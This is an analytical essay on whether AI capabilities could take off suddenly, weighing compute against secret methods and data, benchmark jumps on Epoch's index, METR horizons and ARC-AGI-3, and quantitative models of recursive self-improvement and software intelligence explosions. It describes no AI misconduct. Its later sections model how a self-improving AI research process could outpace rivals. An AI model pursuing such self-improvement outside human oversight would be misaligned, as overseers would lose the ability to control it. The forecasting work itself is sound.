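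The argument is weaker for ideas that look bad in small tests. Suppose a new method's advantage over the Transformer grows with compute, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM does, but the new method only matches the Transformer at 10^20 operations. A researcher who tries it on a small network will see worse results and probably drop it. At 10^26 operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs now, it would be about 200 times as efficient, equal to almost five years of progress at the standard rate. Companies would get this gain at once instead of over several years, because they have far more compute today than anyone had in 2017.

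Something like this may have happened with reasoning. Rewarding a model for correct answers only works if it sometimes gets the answer right. For this reason, Forethought suspects that the method depends strongly on scale, though it notes that nobody has measured the relationship. The same training would probably have done little for GPT-2. Those who can afford large experiments are best placed to discover such methods. If new methods can still produce sudden gains, the record suggests that a company with a huge data centre is more likely to achieve them than an obscure group with a clever program.

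### Whether a secret can beat scale

If a few people could overtake everyone with a better method, some developers should already be getting far better results than their compute would predict. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such developers using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split the differences in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many academic subjects, into parts due to training compute, progress shared by the whole field, and the particular developer's advantage, plus a remainder specific to each model.

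The study found large differences in efficiency. Progress shared across developers between the first and last parts of the period had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. The most efficient developer, Microsoft, got as much from each operation as small developers got from about 60. Models from the same company also varied widely. After allowing for release date and developer, a model near the top of the range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

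Even so, higher compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models. In their equation, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 percent. With equal compute, a model 41 times as efficient as a rival that scored 50 percent would score 78 percent. But training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between the leading models of the first and last periods, enough to raise a score from 50 to 95 percent. GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the study, was somewhat inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

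The largest efficiency gains were among small models. By the end of the period, the major developers needed one-fiftieth as much compute to reach a fixed low score on the test as they had at the start. Part of this gain probably came from larger models. Microsoft trained its small Phi models heavily on text that other AI systems had written, and the study's figures include only the compute for the final model. A developer that gains its advantage this way depends on someone else having already trained a more capable model.

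If a small team had a secret training method 60 times as efficient as everyone else's, but the leading company had 5,000 times as much compute, the team would still be behind by a factor of more than 80. It could sell a cheap model that performs well for its size, but it would not have the best model. The leading company could also adopt the method once it learned of it.

However, the study can compare only the methods developers were using, and almost all developers were training Transformers on large amounts of text. A fundamentally different method could bring a gain far larger than 60-fold, as the Transformer does over the LSTM at large scales. Mertens and colleagues do show that companies' ordinary trade secrets were not enough to put a small developer in front. Their test also has a limited range, and its results are little evidence of whether a model can run a business or do research.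 On a mathematics benchmark, company secrets mattered somewhat more, but compute still explained about three-quarters of the performance of the best models.

### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The equation behind the threefold estimate can't separate the two. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the gain came from the data. Developers used to train on loosely filtered web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, generate additional text with AI systems, and pay experts for examples of difficult work. According to Epoch AI's review, one supplier of such data, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and the largest AI companies spend billions on data.

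Ho finds this persuasive because the code has changed so little. He estimates that training methods become ten times as efficient each year. Over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would make them about a million times as efficient, yet the two networks have similar designs. He also notes that models kept improving during a year in which training compute hardly grew, which scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain. But he isn't sure that data accounts for the whole difference, since some studies that tried to leave out distilled models still found very fast progress.

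Karpathy's nanochat allows a rough check. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, nearly 600 times less. Byrnes offers a possible breakdown in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (software adapted to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learns from a carefully selected collection of educational text. Byrnes chose the factors in his breakdown to show that his account is consistent with the total, and did not measure them, so the breakdown illustrates his account but is not independent evidence for it.

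Clean data may also matter less as models grow. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering out poor text helps small training runs but can harm very large ones, because a large enough model learns something even from poor text. If so, small experiments like nanochat exaggerate how much clean data has contributed to the leading models.

To the extent that Millidge is right, the history of language models gives less support to the idea of a takeoff from a small amount of code. Collecting, writing and checking good data takes money and a lot of work, and each new batch improves only some skills. Neither a rival who copies the program nor a newcomer who invents a better one would have the data.

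### Byrnes's reanalysis

Byrnes uses the same record to argue that a sudden takeoff is possible. He estimates the gain from core learning methods beyond the Transformer at less than tenfold since 2018, or only about 30 percent a year, so he has to explain why people inside the industry report much faster progress. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, and Byrnes thinks Amodei believes the total was at least 3,000-fold over seven years.

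Byrnes suspects that much of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their maximum speed. It buys more chips, and because they are hard to coordinate, the figure drops to 40 percent. Its engineers work for months to bring it back to 60. They may record this as a 1.5-fold improvement, but the company has only gained the performance it expected from the extra chips, which it already counted as growth in compute. This work is valuable and never finished, but its gains are limited because no chip can run at more than 100 percent of its maximum speed. Byrnes also sets aside changes that let models handle much longer documents, whose value he could not estimate, and abilities such as reasoning and understanding images, which are poorly described as savings in compute.

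This account relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it shares the weaknesses of their extrapolation. In the version Byrnes read, their figures accounted for nearly all of the estimated gain but left out improvements that must have contributed something, so he assumes that some of the figures are slightly off. Byrnes also says he feels strange correcting Amodei, who has seen results that no outsider has.

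The Chinchilla correction seems to count against Byrnes's view that researchers soon get the most out of a new method, since a mistake in a basic setting went unnoticed for two years. Byrnes answers that the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and that finding it took many expensive runs. Developers of a brain-like AI that needed little compute could test such settings much faster, and would not have to wait for better data either.

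If the new approach really has those properties, they would explain why its takeoff need not be as gradual as the progress of language models. But no method in the record has had them. The largest algorithmic gains in the record came from ideas that helped much more in experiments with a lot of compute than in those with little. A method that reaches superhuman ability with 10^22 operations would need to show its full advantage at a scale where the Transformer, the most valuable idea so far, was still well short of human ability.

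## Whether measured AI capabilities have risen in jumps

Each improvement in training methods has been worth a few years of progress at most. But what a finished model can do may change suddenly, even if everything that goes into it changes gradually. For example, if a mistake in any step ruins a 20-step job, a model's success rate on the whole job may rise suddenly while its accuracy on each step rises gradually.

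| Success at each step | Jobs finished without a mistake |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

As with the earlier ten-step job, someone who sees only finished jobs may mistake this for a breakthrough, but a researcher with records of the individual steps could have predicted it.

### Emergent abilities

Researchers argued about this effect for several years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one example, versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 operations scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic, and scores rose steeply above that level.

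Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the sharpness in these jumps came from how the tests were scored. The arithmetic tests gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When the researchers instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made abilities appear to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

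Later work found that scoring doesn't explain every jump. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their average error at predicting text. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even with scoring that can register gradual improvement. Anthropic researchers had already found a sharp change inside small networks, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Early in training, a network quickly forms a circuit that copies patterns from earlier in the text, and its ability to use that text improves over a short period. The network's overall error shows only a small bump at that point, so a real jump in one component can be almost invisible in the overall error.

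OpenAI wrote in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that it had forecast the model's success on a set of programming problems using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but that other abilities remained hard to predict.

The dispute was also about how capabilities change with model size, not over time. Developers increased training compute about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, or four- to fivefold a year. A rise in capability that looks almost vertical when plotted against model size could therefore take a year or more to reach the public.

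### Epoch's index and METR's time horizons

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index tracks progress over several years with the method that Ho and colleagues developed for placing models and benchmarks on one scale. When Epoch presented it in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it drew on nearly 40 benchmarks. In simplified form, the method assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

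where each model has one ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a steepness s. If s is 0.3, a model 10 points below a benchmark's difficulty scores 5 percent, one at the same level scores 50, and one 10 points above scores 95. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distances between models have a meaning.

The best score has risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The fit was best when the lines met on 8 April 2024, with the score rising 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3- to 3.1-fold. Because the lines were required to meet, the fit could show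 a change in the rate of progress but not a jump.

The faster pace continued into 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is 16 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, a gain of about 15 points a year.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It times people on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The model itself usually finishes a task much faster than a person would.

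METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Steady doubling fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, describes a later update in which the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months across models from 2024 and 2025, or grew roughly tenfold a year. So the growth rate again changed, though growth looks steady both before and after the change.

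In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Globaia, a website that charts AI data, puts the longest horizon at roughly 17 hours, so METR's chart can no longer reliably distinguish a model that continues the trend from one that far exceeds it.

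Even below 16 hours, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out small jumps. Epoch's data gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a range of 1.8 to 20 hours. That range spans about three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

### The first reasoning models

The best candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 that December. On the index, o1-preview scored about 5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in June, and o1-mini about 6 points more. But Epoch's table gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May, a higher score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the size of the step depends on which models one compares. The last two columns of the table below convert each step into months of progress at Epoch's two rates.

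| Step | Points | Time taken | At 8.3 points a year | At 15.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) to o1-preview (135.2) | 5.2 | 2.8 months | 7.5 months | 4.1 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (132.3) to o1-mini (136.4) | 4.1 | 3.6 months | 5.9 months | 3.2 months |
| o1-mini (136.4) to o1 (142.3) | 5.9 | 3.2 months | 8.4 months | 4.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) to o1 (142.3) | 12.3 | 5.9 months | 17.7 months | 9.5 months |

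o1-mini arrived about two months earlier than the old rate of progress would predict, and o1 about five months earlier, according to AI Impacts' method, which subtracts the time since the previous record. Treating everything between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as a single step gives the largest figure, almost 12 months, compared with the ten years AI Impacts required to count an advance as a jump.

Judged by the later rate, o1-mini came slightly later than expected. But that comparison is partly circular, because Epoch calculated the later rate from data that includes the reasoning models. From o1 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the index rose at about 13 points a year, which is slower than the later rate of 15.5 but much faster than the earlier rate of 8.3. This looks like a small jump in late 2024 together with a lasting increase in the rate.

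Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested that interpretation by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well each curve predicted the results of models released over the next six months. On the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other curves, including some that bend smoothly, predicted the results almost as well.

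A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like this. The comparison also had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Reasoning models may have made less difference in work that is harder to grade.

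METR's figures for individual models don't show a jump in September. In Epoch's copy of the data, the horizon was 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and 22.2 minutes for o1-preview. That increase is a quarter of a doubling, which would have taken less than two months at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, and it took almost three. An updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, reached 29.6 minutes in October. The full o1 reached 39.2 minutes in December, less than two months ahead of the old trend.

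The timing also makes it harder to attribute the whole change to reasoning. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that a fit to METR's data puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, at least six months before o1-preview, and that several models without built-in reasoning are on that trend. Epoch's fit to METR's data puts the start in October 2024, so the date depends on how the fit is done. Epoch also notes that developers made several changes around the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer.

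On this evidence, reasoning models may well have produced a jump worth several months of progress, but the faster growth afterwards mattered more. The increase from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year adds over 14 extra points in two years, compared with the 12-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

### ARC-AGI-3

The most abrupt recent rise was on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple video games that come without instructions. ARC Prize, an organisation that sets tests of general intelligence, launched it in March 2026. Players have to discover each game's rules and goal by trial and error. People can solve all of the games.

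ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic set-up. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports the best score at launch, and its July post *Claude Opus 5* reports the third score in this table.

| Model | When tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At launch in March 2026 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

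ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra as a "noticeable step-function change" in the capabilities of leading models. This test has no earlier trend for comparison, so nobody can say how many years of progress the rise represents. The other scores show that the rise took several models and about half a year rather than a single step, though that would be sudden for almost any other technology.

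Astra's score on the Epoch index was much less unusual. It was 2 points above that of the previous leader, Claude Fable 5.1, or about six weeks of progress at the recent rate. So either Astra improved sharply at a skill that most benchmarks hardly test, or a modest gain in general ability was enough to make it good at these games.

Part of the suddenness probably comes from the games themselves, because a player who can't finish the first level never gets to the later ones. Once the leading models had worked out a game's rules, they generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models that could solve a game to still need many more moves than people. This resembles the 20-step job, where a model fails almost completely until it can do most of the steps.

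The score also depends heavily on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two engineers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent without changing the model. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the game went on. The engineers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary.

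ARC Prize later added a second harness that lets models use features of this kind, and Astra scored 99.9 percent with it. Much of the press compared that figure with Sol's 7.8 percent from the Standard harness. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW points out that the two scores came from different tests and admits that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

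The two settings are the closest example in this record of a jump from a small amount of code. They tripled a score overnight without any new training. But they restored memory that the model already had in OpenAI's products, so outsiders had been underestimating Sol, and the model itself had not improved. Similar gains may still be available for other models and tasks, but the abilities each model already has limit their size.

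### Mythos and the unreleased models

Claude Mythos Preview is another candidate for a jump. If the title of the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* is right, the model is about six months ahead of trend. The post cautions that Mythos may belong to a new, larger tier of Anthropic's models, so extra compute could explain much of the gain, and later models might return to a slower pace. It adds that Anthropic may have prepared its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make the jump look larger on Anthropic's version of the index than on Epoch's.

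METR obtained better data when Anthropic gave it access to internal records from August to October 2026, including scores for models the company had not released. According to Globaia, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 15 points a year until October 2025 and about 29 points a year since then. The second rate is 1.9 times the first, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

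thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding the unreleased models makes that hard to maintain, because they continue to rise at the faster rate. They are also very recent. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October.

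The evidence for a lasting change is still limited. Adding other companies' models reduces the speed-up to 1.4 times, though METR wasn't sure whether that makes the estimate better or worse. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two of METR's reservations: the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine much of the data, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

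A newer public model may extend the rise. Globaia gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, 8 points above Astra's score in September. At the recent rate, an 8-point gain would take six months rather than about two. But Epoch recalculates every score when it adds models or benchmarks, which can move earlier results by a few points. GPT-4 scores 122 in Globaia's chart and 125.8 in Epoch's earlier table, so recalculation could account for a large part of the 8 points.

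### Jumps that these measures could miss

A composite index can hide a jump on one test. If scores on a benchmark rise from 5 to 95 percent within months, Epoch's method can fit the rise with a high slope, s, for that benchmark instead of a large increase in the models' ability. The rise takes 20 points of ability, or about 16 months at the recent rate, if s is 0.3, but only 5 points, or four months, if s is 1.2.

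There is a similar pattern within METR's averages. METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. As models improve, many individual tasks may therefore go quickly from impossible to routine, but at different times, so the horizon rises smoothly. A general takeoff would require a great many tasks to change together, unless a few mattered far more than the rest.

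Converting points into months also assumes that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay from an Effective Altruism forum, compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions determine the spacing between scores. The essay adds that Epoch's index and METR's horizons may share a measurement error, since people design benchmarks with existing models in mind. In that case, the speed-ups that both measures show in 2024 would not independently confirm each other.

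The timing of releases can create or conceal a jump. If a company's models improve steadily by 15 points a year but it releases one only every eight months, the public sees steps of 10 points. A company could also make a real leap and keep the model for its own use. METR's visit to Anthropic showed that the gap between internal and public models can span several models, and outsiders have no comparable record for other companies.

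All of the models that set records on the index are large neural networks trained mainly on human text. Reasoning models were the biggest change of method among them, but their developers started from existing language models, so the new method began close to the best level at the time. A method that learned from scratch, like the brain-like AI Byrnes expects, would start far below it. If its first version scored 60 on the index and it gained 10 points a month, it would take over ten months to reach Astra's 166, and the record of best scores would show nothing unusual during that time. Three months later it would be 30 points ahead of Astra, which is about two years of progress at the recent rate.

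## Whether AI that improves its own code changes the picture

A modest program could also become powerful by improving itself. The mathematician I. J. Good described this route in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes his argument and uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for everything from humans doing almost all of the research to AI doing most of it.

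Present AI systems store most of their knowledge in their weights, so self-improvement involves more than a program rewriting its own source code. To improve a language model, an AI has to think of a change to the training method or the data, test it in experiments and train a successor. This is the work of a whole research department, and it takes chips and time as well as ideas.

### Linear, exponential and explosive growth

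Suppose human researchers raise an AI's intelligence, I, by a constant amount each year:

dI/dt = c

An AI that starts at 100 and gains 10 points a year reaches 600 after 50 years. Now suppose the AI does the research itself, and the effort it contributes is proportional to its intelligence:

dI/dt = k × I

If k is 10 percent a year, compounded annually, the AI starts at the same pace but reaches about 11,700 after 50 years. In Bostrom's relation, effort has grown while recalcitrance, the difficulty of each further gain, has stayed the same.

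Exponential growth has a constant percentage growth rate. An explosion requires that rate to rise, as it does if dI/dt is proportional to I². An AI that starts at 100 and initially gains 10 points a year would then take five years to reach 200, two and a half more to reach 400, and would pass every finite level within ten years. No real system can do that, so the equation must eventually fail, but it might describe events well until then.

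In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky compares the start of such a process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team stacked uranium and graphite with control rods to absorb neutrons, then withdrew the last rod in steps. After each step the reaction levelled off, until the final step raised the average number of new neutrons per neutron to 1.0006 and the reaction began doubling about every two minutes. Yudkowsky argues that there is likewise a huge difference between an AI improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement leads to a total of about 1,700 before the process stops, while at 1.0006 the process never stops, and the 10,000th round produces about 400 times as many improvements as the first.

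The analogy shows how steady work by the builders can lead to an abrupt change in what they have built, but it doesn't show that AI will cross such a threshold or how fast it would improve afterwards. In the reactor, each doubling took minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged seconds late. In AI, the delay is the time needed to test ideas and train a successor. If each round takes six months, then even if every improvement leads to 1.5 more, growth is only 50 percent every six months. The number of further improvements can also fall as researchers use up the easy ones. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore proposes measuring the length of the cycle and the growing difficulty of progress, as well as the strength of the feedback.

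### Harder problems and bottlenecks

Tomasik and Hanson object that problems get harder as a field advances. If the effort needed for each gain rises in proportion to the intelligence already reached, the added difficulty cancels out a self-improving AI's added ability, and its intelligence grows only linearly. If difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows.

There is good evidence that research usually gets harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found rising research effort and falling research productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. But the paper points out that progress can still speed up if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. This depends on the workforce growing faster than the difficulty.

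The second objection is that other parts of the process become bottlenecks. If AI does 90 percent of the research work 100 times as fast as people did, and people still do the rest, the whole process is only about 9 times as fast. Making the AI another ten times faster raises this to just under 10 times. This is a strong reason to expect modest gains while people still do an essential part of the work. But it also allows for a sharp rise later, since handing the last 10 percent to the AI would raise the speed from about 9 times to 100 times. Whether this happens depends on the last bottleneck, since AI might replace a human reviewer within a day, but a shortage of chips would last much longer.

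Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, even when AI models are central to their own development. As a company adds agents and compute, more of the work is lost or repeated, much as it is in large human organisations.

### Doublings of software per doubling of research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses the objection about harder problems as a number that researchers can try to measure. It considers what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the tools around a model. Software counts as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers, or when another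 improvement is just as useful.

The number r is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple to make the software twice as good.

Each doubling of software also doubles the number of AI researchers. A doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers share the work, so

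time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows three doublings for each value of r. It starts with one team of AI researchers that does one unit of research a month and needs four units for the first doubling.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of teams | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Research needed if r = 2 | 4 units | 5.7 units | 8 units |
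| Time taken if r = 2 | 4 months | 2.8 months | 2 months |
| Research needed if r = 0.5 | 4 units | 16 units | 64 units |
| Time taken if r = 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |

Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but when r is 2, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes four months.

The value of r also affects whether one project leaves the others behind. Suppose a second project starts four months after the first and has the same equipment. When the leader completes its first doubling, its software is twice as good as its rival's. By the end of the leader's third doubling, its software is more than three times as good as the rival's if r is 2, but only about 14 percent better if r is 0.5. Recursive self-improvement can therefore turn a small lead into a decisive one only if r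 stays above 1 for long enough and the rival can't copy what the leader has found.

Software progress can be fast for a while even as it slows down. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling then takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They suggest that this very roughly matches the current yearly improvement of leading AI from software and hardware together, and the 30-fold gain would start from systems that can already do all AI research.

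### The evidence on r

Researchers can estimate r today by comparing growth in human research effort with growth in software efficiency. Eth and Davidson collected estimates for several fields, most of them from Epoch.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of data needed | 1.6 |
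| SAT solvers | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The image-recognition figure is probably the most relevant, but its range includes values below 1. It also measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores their skill and equipment. The last figure is very rough. It compares a median improvement of 28 percent a year, from Sherry and Thompson's survey of algorithms, with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, though most programmers were not trying to improve those algorithms.

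Eth and Davidson raised the estimate of r for AI to between 1 and 4, because most of these figures leave out gains from later training and from new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.5, the first three doublings take seven months and the fourth takes another eight. If r stays at 2, the formula gives unlimited progress in about three and a half months. They concluded that a software explosion was "at least decently likely", but that nobody could be confident either way.

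### Experiments need compute

The adjustment for fixed hardware reflects the serious objection that AI researchers can't learn much without running experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Epoch in which only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a few thousand people now use would spend most of their time waiting. Past software progress may also have depended on growing hardware, because each new scale of computing gave researchers new easy improvements to find.

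Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI systems doing the research could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, and predict the results of large training runs from small ones. Some improvements, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model, need few large experiments.

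These answers are plausible for many kinds of work, but small experiments may not reliably predict how well an idea will work at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, so researchers limited to small experiments might have underestimated the most valuable idea in the history of language models.

Scale creates a further difficulty, which Cunningham and colleagues illustrate with a deliberately extreme model:

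capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100 and A at 50, capability is 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles it to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until someone buys more chips. If real algorithms behave even partly like this, automated research could produce excellent methods that nobody has enough compute to use. They also consider a more hopeful explanation, that developers found algorithms suited to ever larger scales because they were buying ever more chips. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at the current scale.

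Nobody has settled how well more thinking can make up for less compute. A study that tried to estimate this from AI companies' spending was inconclusive. In interviews for *AI 2027*, researchers guessed that with a tenth of their compute they would progress 40 percent more slowly, which suggests that cutting compute slows progress, but by a smaller proportion than the cut.

Training time is a separate bottleneck, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency improvement to shorten training. A 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain to improve the model. They think retraining would probably delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent one.

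### Simulating a software explosion

A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), tries to estimate how far such a process would go. It uses a formula much like the one above, with one more quantity, p:

time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The new quantity reflects how adding researchers helps less when they get in each other's way and share a fixed amount of compute. At the median value of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers overnight would speed up progress by only 23 percent. Both the acceleration and the slowdown are therefore more gradual. With r at 2, successive doublings take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months, instead of 4, 2.8 and 2. With r at 0.5, they take 4, 4.9 and 6.1 months.

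The model also limits how good software can get. As software approaches that limit, r falls steadily to zero, so every explosion eventually ends. Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges.

| Assumption | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress when AI takes over research | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| r at that point | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
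| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The results give the chance of a burst of progress of a given size. Size is measured in years of progress at the recent rate, counting improvements in both compute and software.

| Size of the burst | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress | 57% | 41% |
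| At least 10 years of progress | 18% | 12% |

Forethought rounds the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and advises readers not to trust the exact numbers. For comparison, it took about three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach o3, a reasoning model from 2025. A burst of this kind would start with AI that can already replace every researcher at an AI company, so three more years of progress could take it well beyond the best people in many fields. That much progress within four months would count as a hard takeoff by most definitions.

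The one-year figures depend mainly on the assumed initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that software supplied half of recent progress, so three years of overall progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before. Forethought spread its guesses for the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 32. About 60 percent of that range is above 6, and about 17 percent is above 20, the speed-up needed for ten years of progress. A constant speed-up with no feedback would therefore give almost the same results over one year. Feedback matters more when the same progress has to happen in less time. Over four months, a constant speed-up would produce three years of progress in only about 21 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent in the simulation.

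Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up rests mostly on judgement. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking. Its economic model turns this into a 15-fold speed-up. Five AI researchers estimated speed-ups from 2-fold to 20-fold for AI progress as a whole. But less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements by then, so Forethought chose a lower median of 8-fold.

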